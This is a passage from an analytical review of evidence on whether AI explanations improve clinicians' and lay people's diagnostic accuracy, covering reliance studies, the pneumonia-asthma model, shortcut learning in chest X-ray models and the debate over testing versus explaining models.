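Rationales had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but rationales did significantly widen the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice. This is good evidence that they made people defer to the AI more.

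For example, the AI misclassified an irregular but benign mole as melanoma, with the rationale that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is one of the standard warning signs of melanoma, which the participants had just read about in a tutorial. But benign moles can be asymmetrical too, and people without medical training have little idea how often.

Lay people also responded to rationales that experts considered poor. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the dermatologists rated its explanation low, lay people gained about 11 points more from a rationale than from a heat map, and about 9 more than from similar images. This helped them because the AI was right, but they would have had the same reason to believe a poor rationale for a wrong diagnosis.

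With AI, participants improved mainly by mistaking fewer harmless moles for cancer. Their accuracy rose by 11.1 points on these moles and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on melanomas. A tool like this could therefore spare people unnecessary worry without helping them find more cancers.

### Whether physicians did better without explanations

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

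In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports for MIT that clinicians in this experiment performed best with only the model's prediction. But Xu and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that physicians benefited from the assistance whether or not the AI was right. The preprint's results do not fully support either description.

| Shown with the prediction | Gain in accuracy of first diagnosis | Gain in share of cases with the right diagnosis among the three |
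|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
| Heat map | 21.6 points | 48.8 points |
| Similar images | 21.0 points | 43.8 points |
| Written rationale | 17.7 points | 36.9 points |

Physicians' diagnoses improved substantially in every group. For the first diagnosis, the improvement was 8.1 points smaller with a rationale than with the prediction alone, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−20.7 to 4.4 points) includes zero. With about 38 physicians per type of explanation, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The ranking also depends on the measure, since heat maps did best when a correct answer among any of the three diagnoses counted.

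So the experiment does not show that physicians do best without explanations, but it also gives no evidence that explanations made them more accurate than the prediction alone did. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same figures from the published version, 25.8 and 17.7 points, and says the difference is not significant.

The gains came from cases where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any type of explanation. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time. If their accuracy was about that low before they saw the AI's answer, even complete deference to wrong advice could have lowered it by only about 11 points. The lay people started at about 70% on their easier task, so their accuracy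 could fall much further.

The physicians also made poor use of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while copying the AI would have been right about 79% of the time. They may have seemed to resist wrong advice partly because they were generally reluctant to put the AI's diagnosis first, which protected them from its errors but also made them miss many correct answers.

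Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

However, this measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge. A typical participant saw two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and could then count as deferential. Physicians may therefore have scored better because they knew more dermatology, even if they were no better at resisting advice.

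Rationales may also have helped physicians by making their confidence a better guide to whether a diagnosis was right, which is the opposite of false security. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with rationales, but only 0.08 without AI. For lay people, however, rationales weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

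The table compares the average effect of adding an explanation to advice. A positive figure means that participants did better with the explanation.

| Study | Participants | Explanation | Effect compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | 457 hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | The same clinicians | Heat map | About +2 points, not significant |
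| Senoner and colleagues | Radiologists | Heat map | +4.7 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | Specialist criteria | +2.8 points |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Heat maps and examples | Error 1.4 days smaller, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues, moles | 623 lay people | Written rationale | +2.9 points, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues, skin conditions | 153 physicians | Written rationale | −8.1 points, not significant |

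The findings disagree less than the headlines suggest. Most of the average effects are slightly positive, and the one large negative estimate is very uncertain, so these results give no reason to think that explanations usually make clinicians less accurate. The critics could still be right, because average accuracy can improve even while people become more likely to follow wrong advice, as happened with the lay people.

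The AI's error rate strongly affects the average. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $g$ the accuracy that an explanation adds in those cases, and $h$ the accuracy it costs when the AI is wrong. The average effect is then

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,h$$

For lay people, reading rationales raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right ($g$) and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong ($h$). The AI was right in 83.3% of cases, so the average gain was 2.9 points. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right half the time, rationales would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points. If the AI was right 95% of the time, they would raise it by about 4.2 points. Rationales would have no net effect on accuracy if the AI was right about 58% of the time.

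Two research teams could therefore observe the same behaviour and report opposite effects because one chose harder cases. The formula also treats all mistakes as equal, even though a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary referral.

Expertise probably matters, but the evidence is mixed. In a study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, which Nicolson and colleagues summarise, explanations helped people who were not specialists in reading X-rays but did not significantly improve specialists' accuracy. Explanations did help the specialists in Senoner's study of radiologists and Chanda's study of dermatologists. Among the ten clinicians who judged ultrasound images, neither age nor experience predicted who would do better with explanations.

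It may be more useful to distinguish explanations by whether the reader can check them against the case, as Cohen and colleagues' logic questions and visual puzzles suggest. A dermatologist can see whether a mole has the pattern that the system names, while the lay people could see that a mole was asymmetrical but could not judge what that implied. None of the experiments in the table tested this distinction directly.

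Another possible cause is whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues asked some participants to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and showed others the AI's answer and explanation from the start. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* nevertheless reports that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its answer first, especially when it came with a rationale. For physicians shown rationales, the raw increase was 19 percentage points, but after adjustment for differences between the groups it was about 12 points and no longer statistically significant.

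Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first, as Sánchez describes, is still a sensible precaution. But Xu and colleagues overstate their result when they call it clear evidence for working in that order.

### Trust as an outcome

Many studies of XAI measure trust instead of accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues define trust as an attitude towards the model and reliance as a behaviour, how much the model changes a person's decision. Both differ from confidence, which is how sure a person is of their own decision. An explanation can change one of these without changing the others.

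In their ultrasound experiment, explanations slightly raised confidence, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, without significantly changing trust, reliance or accuracy. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, though this could be chance. By the end of the study, the clinicians were also significantly less comfortable with the idea of using such models in their own practice. In Chanda's first experiment, by contrast, explanations raised trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy.

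Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are not a reliable substitute for measuring its effect. In the ultrasound experiment, those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. But in a prescribing experiment by Myura Nagendran and colleagues, cited by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians' opinions of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much it influenced them.

The systematic reviews contain little strong evidence on either outcome. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for clarity and trust. A survey cannot show whether the maps improved anyone's decisions. Another found that counterfactual explanations produced more trust, understanding and satisfaction than two other methods,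 but its 118 participants were not experts.

Higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found 11 that reported a good match between clinicians' trust and the AI's competence. These studies also reported benefits such as more accurate diagnoses or greater reliance on correct outputs. In one, clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But three of the 11 found over-reliance or related biases, particularly when clinicians were short of time or found the explanations highly reassuring.

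## Rejecting an accurate model because its explanation looks wrong

Explanations can also make people trust a model too little. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* warns of false dismissal, the rejection of an accurate model because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. Suppose a hospital committee is considering a sepsis model that has performed well on the hospital's own patients. The SHAP chart ranks the day of the week among the most important inputs, and the committee rejects the model because the day has no biological connection to sepsis. But the day could still be a useful input, because if doctors order fewer routine blood tests at weekends, a patient who has one on a Sunday is probably sicker than average.

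Under-reliance, by contrast, means overriding correct advice about one patient. A doctor who overrides a sepsis alert can examine the patient, and may well follow the next alert. The committee's decision affects every future patient, and the most relevant evidence for it is how the model performed in testing. The Copenhagen dispatchers rarely acted on cardiac arrest alerts that came without an explanation, so frequent under-reliance is not evidence that explanations lead people to reject good models.

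### From an odd feature to an unsound model

The committee member reasoned that the model must be unsound because it uses an implausible feature. Here, a model is sound if its estimates are accurate enough for the patients and the decision in question.

Carriero and colleagues argue that a correlation in an unexpected direction does not necessarily mean a model works badly, and that explanations are therefore a poor way to judge face validity (whether a model looks reasonable to an expert). Their simulated kidney model ranked insulin first and reversed the effect of age, yet it was accurate and well calibrated.

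One counterexample shows that the inference can fail, but it could still be a good rule of thumb, depending on how much more often implausible features appear in flawed models than in sound ones. The real frequencies are unknown, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 80% of candidate models are sound, and an implausible feature ranks first in the explanation for 40% of sound models and 60% of flawed ones. The table applies these figures to 1,000 models.

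| | Implausible leading feature | Plausible leading feature | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound models | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Flawed models | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Share that are sound | 73% | 86% | 80% |

A hospital that rejected every model with an implausible leading feature would reject 440 models, of which 320 (73%) would be sound. It would avoid 120 of the 200 flawed models but lose 40% of the sound ones. The models it kept would be only slightly better on average than the ones it started with.

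In general, if $q$ is the share of candidate models that are sound, and $s$ and $f$ are the shares of sound and flawed models with an implausible leading feature, then

$$\text{share of rejected models that are sound}=\frac{q\,s}{q\,s+(1-q)\,f}$$

If 80% of models are sound and clinicians reject those whose explanations show implausible features, most rejections will be correct only if flawed models show such features more than four times as often as sound ones.

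| Sound models with an implausible leading feature | Flawed models with one | Rejected models that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 73% (320 of 440) |
| 40% | 100% | 62% (320 of 520) |
| 20% | 80% | 50% (160 of 320) |
| 5% | 90% | 18% (40 of 220) |

If 40% of sound models look odd, most rejections are mistakes even when every flawed model looks odd too. Rejecting odd-looking models works well only if sound models rarely look odd. It also works better when fewer of the candidates are sound. If 40% of sound models and 60% of flawed ones look odd, as before, but only half of the candidates are sound, 40% of the rejected models would be sound.

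The rule can still be a good one when a high share of its rejections are mistaken, because using a flawed model may do much more harm than using a sound one does good. In the original example, the models with an implausible leading feature include 2.7 sound ones for every flawed one, so using them all would do net harm if a flawed model did more than 2.7 times as much harm as a sound one did good. For models with a plausible leading feature, the threshold is 6. A hospital with no other information should therefore accept every model if the ratio of harm to benefit is below 2.7 and reject every model if it is above 6. The explanation would change its decision only between those values. Few hospitals have to rely on the explanation alone, since they can usually investigate the odd feature or test the model further before deciding.

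These figures concern only the leading feature. A reviewer who checks the whole list is much more likely to find something odd. If a sound model has 46 inputs, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking wrong to an expert, there is a 91% chance that at least one will.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real case, a project that began in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying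 from pneumonia.

Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) describes how the team showed the rule to its doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than the others.

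The medical literature sometimes calls this correlation spurious. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms* does so, and presents the case as a warning against naively accepting a black box's outputs. The correlation was spurious only in the sense that asthma itself did not protect anyone. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, and this was not an accident of sampling.

### For which use the model was wrong

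A hypothetical group of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma, shows why it matters how a model is used. All 100 asthmatics go to intensive care, and 5 die. Among the other 900 patients, 99 die (11%). If the hospital had sent the asthmatics home, 20 of them would have died. A model trained on these records would correctly put asthmatics' risk of death at 5%, as long as the hospital kept treating them the same way.

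An insurer forecasting deaths under current care needs that figure, and "correcting" the model would make its forecast worse. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the risk without intensive care, which is 20%. If it sent home everyone with an estimated risk below 6%, it would send home all 100 asthmatics, and 15 more of them would die. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) likewise says that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

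So the insurer would be wrong to reject the unrepaired model and the hospital would be right to, although both would see the same explanation. Acting on the model's predictions would lead the hospital to withdraw the care that produced the pattern, while the insurer's forecast would leave that care unchanged. The reversed age effect in the simulated kidney model is likewise no reason to reject it, since diagnosing patients already in hospital does not change who is admitted. A reviewer can't tell from a SHAP chart whether using a model will change what produced a pattern, and the doctors on the pneumonia project could tell only because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics.

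The project's decision to drop the neural networks and use logistic regression is harder to judge. Nobody had seen an explanation of the networks, but the team assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based program had. Logistic regression had learned it too, but there the researchers could simply change the weight for asthma from negative to positive, or set it to zero.

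The team also had ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they had not discovered. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network that had learned from their good results could recommend sending them home. The team gave up accuracy to avoid such risks. That was a reasonable precaution for a model that would decide who was admitted, but it remains unclear whether the networks had other dangerous faults, and so whether the choice helped or harmed patients.

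Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues avoided much of this trade-off by using a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions (GA2M). A GA2M adds up a separate risk score for each input and for selected pairs of inputs, and a doctor can view every score as a graph. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a more complex method.

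The GA2M also gave lower risks to patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect this is because these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw the graph for any of these inputs. Caruana advises developers to leave suspicious inputs in the model during training and edit their graphs afterwards. If they removed asthma before training, the model could pick up much of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing, where it would be harder to notice.

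Editing the model to set the asthma score to zero gives asthmatics the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma, which is still too low if they are sent home. The records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment, so experts have to estimate the right score from other evidence.

The case is a problem for critics who want testing to replace explanation. Patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so a model scored better if it had learned that asthmatics die less often. Caruana concludes that high accuracy is not enough and that using a model without understanding it means "flying blind". A critic could reply that the danger came from a mismatch between the test and the intended use, and that a careful developer could have spotted it by asking how hospitals had treated the patients. In practice, though, a readable rule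 prompted that question.

Caruana also reports finding problems like this in every new dataset. This is a strong reason to inspect models before use, but it also supports the critics' warning that accurate models may be wrongly dismissed. If nearly every model contains an odd pattern, finding one does little to help choose between models. The pneumonia team used the asthma rule well by asking doctors where it came from and whether it mattered for the decision to admit patients.

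### Signals that experts did not know about

The doctors could explain the asthma pattern once they thought about it, but sometimes experts have no explanation because nobody has discovered one yet. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from more than 280,000 patients. The network distinguished men's eyes from women's with an AUROC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no difference they could use to do so. An ophthalmologist who saw a heart disease model rely on "sex, as read from the retina" would have had good grounds to suspect a mistake, even though the signal was real.

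Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported a similar result for race in 2022. Their networks identified patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99, which radiologists cannot do. The networks still performed well after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could not recognise them as X-rays. Differences in body size and bone density did not account for the result. In 2024 William Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays influences such predictions, so part of the signal may come from the procedure rather than the patient's body.

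In both cases, experts' inability to see what the model detected would have been a bad reason to conclude that it was wrong. An expert's sense of what is plausible depends on existing medical knowledge, and it is least reliable where a model has found something new.

But a model that relies on a real signal can still be unsafe. If doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients, a model trained on their diagnoses could detect race from the X-ray and repeat the error. This risk is similar to that of the shortcuts audits have found in other models. A hospital that learns its pneumonia model responds to race should check whether the model misses more disease in some groups than in others. It should not dismiss the finding as impossible, or accept the model because the signal is real.

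These two cases show how an expert could wrongly dismiss an accurate model, but not how often this happens. The researchers built their networks to predict sex and race, and no hospital rejected an accurate diagnostic model because of the results.

### The brain haemorrhage trial

There is much better evidence on how clinicians treat single pieces of advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for brain bleeds on CT scans. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

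*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a study of 50 expert radiologists and 75 novices. Each participant reviewed the same 50 cases in three sessions, in random order. They worked without AI in one session, saw the AI's prediction in another, and saw the prediction with annotations on the scan in another. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Under-reliance on correct advice reduced participants' diagnostic performance more than over-reliance on wrong advice did. Under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty, so clinicians seem to have overridden the AI mostly when they were unsure themselves. Annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly in the more difficult cases with bleeding.

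Yesil reports that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct annotated advice as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with this advice. Reading time fell by only 1.8 seconds per scan, a difference that could be due to chance.

In this trial, clinicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, and annotations reduced those unwarranted rejections. This counts against part of the critics' case, since they warn that explanations cause such rejections. It also suggests that the main danger of explanations is not false security, which would make clinicians too ready to agree.

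Two features of the trial limit this conclusion. The odds ratio of 1.84 compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. The balance between under-reliance and over-reliance also depends on the mix of right and wrong predictions. With 40 right and 10 wrong predictions, a clinician who overrode 10% of the right ones and followed 30% of the wrong ones would make four errors of under-reliance and three of over-reliance, despite being much worse at handling wrong advice. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily become the larger problem.

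The annotations were also unlikely to look absurd when the advice was right, because a radiologist could look at the marked spot on the scan and see the blood. The trial did not test how clinicians respond when an accurate model comes with an odd explanation, such as a chart in which asthma appears to protect people from pneumonia.

Other studies have also found that clinicians give AI too little weight. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. The six tasks included knee MRI, spinal X-rays and ECGs. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring it was more common and more damaging than following it too readily. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper in which Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists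 partly underweighted the AI's information relative to their own. They concluded that, unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

By contrast, an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues, *Do as AI say* (2021), found that physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI or a human made little difference.

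### Evidence on rejecting whole models

None of these experiments measured whether participants would wrongly reject a whole model. They diagnosed patients using a model the researchers had chosen. A clinician might override many correct predictions and still want the hospital to keep the system, or follow nearly all of them and vote against buying it after seeing a strange SHAP chart.

However, experience with one prediction can affect how people judge the next. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared its results with those of the 2021 study, whose participants had seen both right and wrong advice. Those participants had rated even the correct advice lower, possibly because they had seen the AI make mistakes, though the two groups also differed in expertise.

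In a 2015 study outside medicine, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money at stake. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. A similar study could test whether clinicians reject an accurate model because its explanation looks wrong. All the clinicians would see the same test results for the model, but each would be randomly shown either a plausible or an implausible explanation. The difference between the two groups in how many chose to use the model would measure the explanation's effect.

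The nearest thing to a clinical example comes from the ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues. One participant stopped looking at the model's estimates, even though the model was far more accurate than the clinicians were on their own, and blamed the explanations in a written comment. But this is a single case, and the participant did not say whether the explanations conflicted with medical knowledge or were simply unhelpful.

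## Testing a model instead of explaining it

A hospital that cannot judge a model by its explanation still has to decide whether to use it. The critics' sixth premise is that the hospital should base this decision on testing. Three kinds of study count as testing, and each measures something different.

| Study | Patients | What it can establish | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Set aside from the data used to build the model | The model did more than memorise its training patients | Anything peculiar to the hospitals that supplied the data |
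| External validation | From other places or later periods | The model is accurate for those patients too | Shortcuts that also work there, and how clinicians respond to the output |
| Impact study | Treated with or without the model, ideally at random | Using the model improves decisions or health | Harm to a minority, and later changes in the model or its patients |

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable link to the disease, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. Internal validation rarely exposes shortcuts, because the same label also predicts the disease in the patients developers set aside for validation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives this as the reason models that rely on shortcuts score well throughout development.

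An impact study can show an average benefit even when the model harms some patients. If a model lowers the risk of death by 1.5 percentage points for 90% of patients and raises it by 3.5 points for the other 10%, the study will show an average improvement of one point.

### The comparison with drugs

The best-known argument for relying on tests compares AI with medicines. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that the mechanism of lithium, a mood stabiliser, is still uncertain. London considers careful testing a better guide than theories about mechanisms, which have often turned out to be wrong. Choosing a simpler but less accurate model means more wrong diagnoses, and London calls a blanket preference for such models a "lethal prejudice". London would allow each system only for the tasks on which it has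 proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

Liam McCoy and colleagues connect this argument to evidence-based medicine, which generally ranks reasoning about mechanisms below the results of good trials. They compare explaining an AI system to explaining how a drug works. Either explanation can be useful if it improves performance or trust, but it isn't valuable in itself.

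One weakness of the comparison is that a drug's effect usually carries over to other hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures reflect the quality of the model and its training data, and that a model with sensible explanations can also fail in a new hospital. That is true, but other hospitals can still learn less from one good study of a model than from one good drug trial.

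Blackman and Veerapen also quote the objection that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient matter. The doctor can withhold the drug if, for example, the trials included few people of the patient's age. They answer that doctors can compare a patient with a black box's training data in the same way. Doctors can do this only if the developer publishes a description of the data.

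Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison, on the grounds that hospitals allow only specialists to operate X-ray machines because users of a complex device need to understand it well enough to control its failures. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, draw the opposite lesson from MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them. Both examples seem right. A radiographer needs to know that movement blurs a scan, but not the physics of the magnet. Clinicians who use AI likewise need to know when it tends to fail, and could learn this from test results as well as from explanations.

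Drug trials measure what happens to patients, while most studies of prediction models measure accuracy on stored records. The critics' comparison with drugs therefore supports trusting a black box that has passed an impact study, but not one that only has a high AUROC.

### Reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma give a philosophical basis for trusting a model that nobody understands. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot describe the process. In their version, computational reliabilism, hospital staff may trust the chemotherapy doses that a program calculates because the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. They use four indicators of reliability:

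- comparison of the program's output with known solutions and real data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on arbitrary features of the model
- the program's history of successes and failures
- the judgment of experts

They also argue that explanations cannot provide this basis. If program P explains black box A, the user needs a reason to believe P, which is usually opaque as well. A third program could explain P, but it would raise the same problem.

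This shows that trust cannot rest on explanations alone, but explanations may still be useful. Reliabilists do not require anyone to understand P, so by their standard an explanation method could earn trust by doing well in tests of faithfulness, although many have done badly. Durán and Jongsma allow for this because they accept transparency as a further indicator of reliability. Their *Response to our reviewers* (2021) adds that more indicators can be added to the list and that their ranking is not fixed.

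Deciding which record counts is a harder problem. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A good record justifies trust only in similar circumstances, and people who do not know what a model relies on may not know which similarities matter. If the model relies on a scanner's label, its record at one hospital is weak evidence of how it will perform at another with identical patients but different scanners.

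Durán and Jongsma consider reliability necessary but not sufficient for acting on a program's result. They imagine a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Even if the prediction is reliable, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms, to spare the baby the side effects.

### Whether medicine has to choose

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. They think every medical AI system needs thorough evaluation, and that whether it also needs explanations depends on how it is used. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need them, while a tool that predicts complications might.

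They also stress that trials have limits. Trials often include unrepresentative patients, go out of date quickly and cost a great deal. The expense is partly a matter of size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each group. For a fall from 10% to 9%, that is about 13,500 patients per group. Few developers could afford to repeat such a trial for every new version of a model.

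Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial. This would save money but risks discarding a good model, so an odd explanation is a better reason to investigate a model than to reject it. In *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo (2022) makes a similar suggestion from the philosophy of statistics, where a severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. Mayo supports clinical trials where feasible, but would also like explanation methods that probe black boxes for faults instead of just imitating them.

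Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, object to London's emphasis on accuracy. Patients benefit from a model only through what clinicians do with it, so a less accurate model that clinicians understand might serve patients better. Suppose clinicians alone are right 75% of the time. They follow the advice of a 90% accurate black box in half of cases, and that of an 85% accurate interpretable model in 90% of cases. If they follow right and wrong advice equally often, they will be right 82.5% of the time with the black box and 84% with the interpretable model.

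Those figures are invented, and the argument holds only if clinicians follow a model more often when they understand it. Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that people are particularly likely to reject algorithms they find opaque. But explanations can also discourage clinicians from following a model, as happened with one clinician in the ultrasound experiment. Only a study of clinicians using both models could show which is better for patients, so the objection is an argument for impact studies.

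### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how badly internal validation can mislead. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, or both. They then tested each model on new X-rays from these two hospitals and from a hospital network in Indiana. The table shows the AUROCs.

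| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined patients, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each hospital's patients separately. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20% of the others. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 73% of the time and tie them another 25% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would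 be about 0.86.

The Indiana test showed that the internal score of 0.931 was far too high. However, the combined network still scored highest of the three in Indiana, so the test cast more doubt on the internal score than on the network itself. The Indiana data also included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so all the Indiana scores are imprecise.

To confirm the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

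Explanations played a smaller part. The researchers trained another network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to the metal markers technicians place in a corner of the image to show left and right. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the markers would not have removed the shortcut.

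A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

External validation would not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and a model might learn to detect the tube rather than the collapse. Zech and colleagues warn that models relying on common medical practice may do well at other hospitals yet be of little clinical use. In an emergency department, such a model could miss patients who had not yet received a tube.

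### The audit of COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what the models had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

The usual training data combined two unrelated collections. The 408 COVID-19 images came mostly from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from the NIH. A model could use any systematic difference between the collections to predict the diagnosis. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Models trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the original collections, even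 though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

These tests revealed the failure and pointed to shortcuts as the likely cause, but did not identify the shortcuts. The researchers used explanation methods to find them. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained other networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like those with it, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also altered the markers and borders.

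DeGrave and colleagues checked these suspicions directly. They swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, and the models' predictions changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top of an image, where it more often appeared in COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted odds of the disease.

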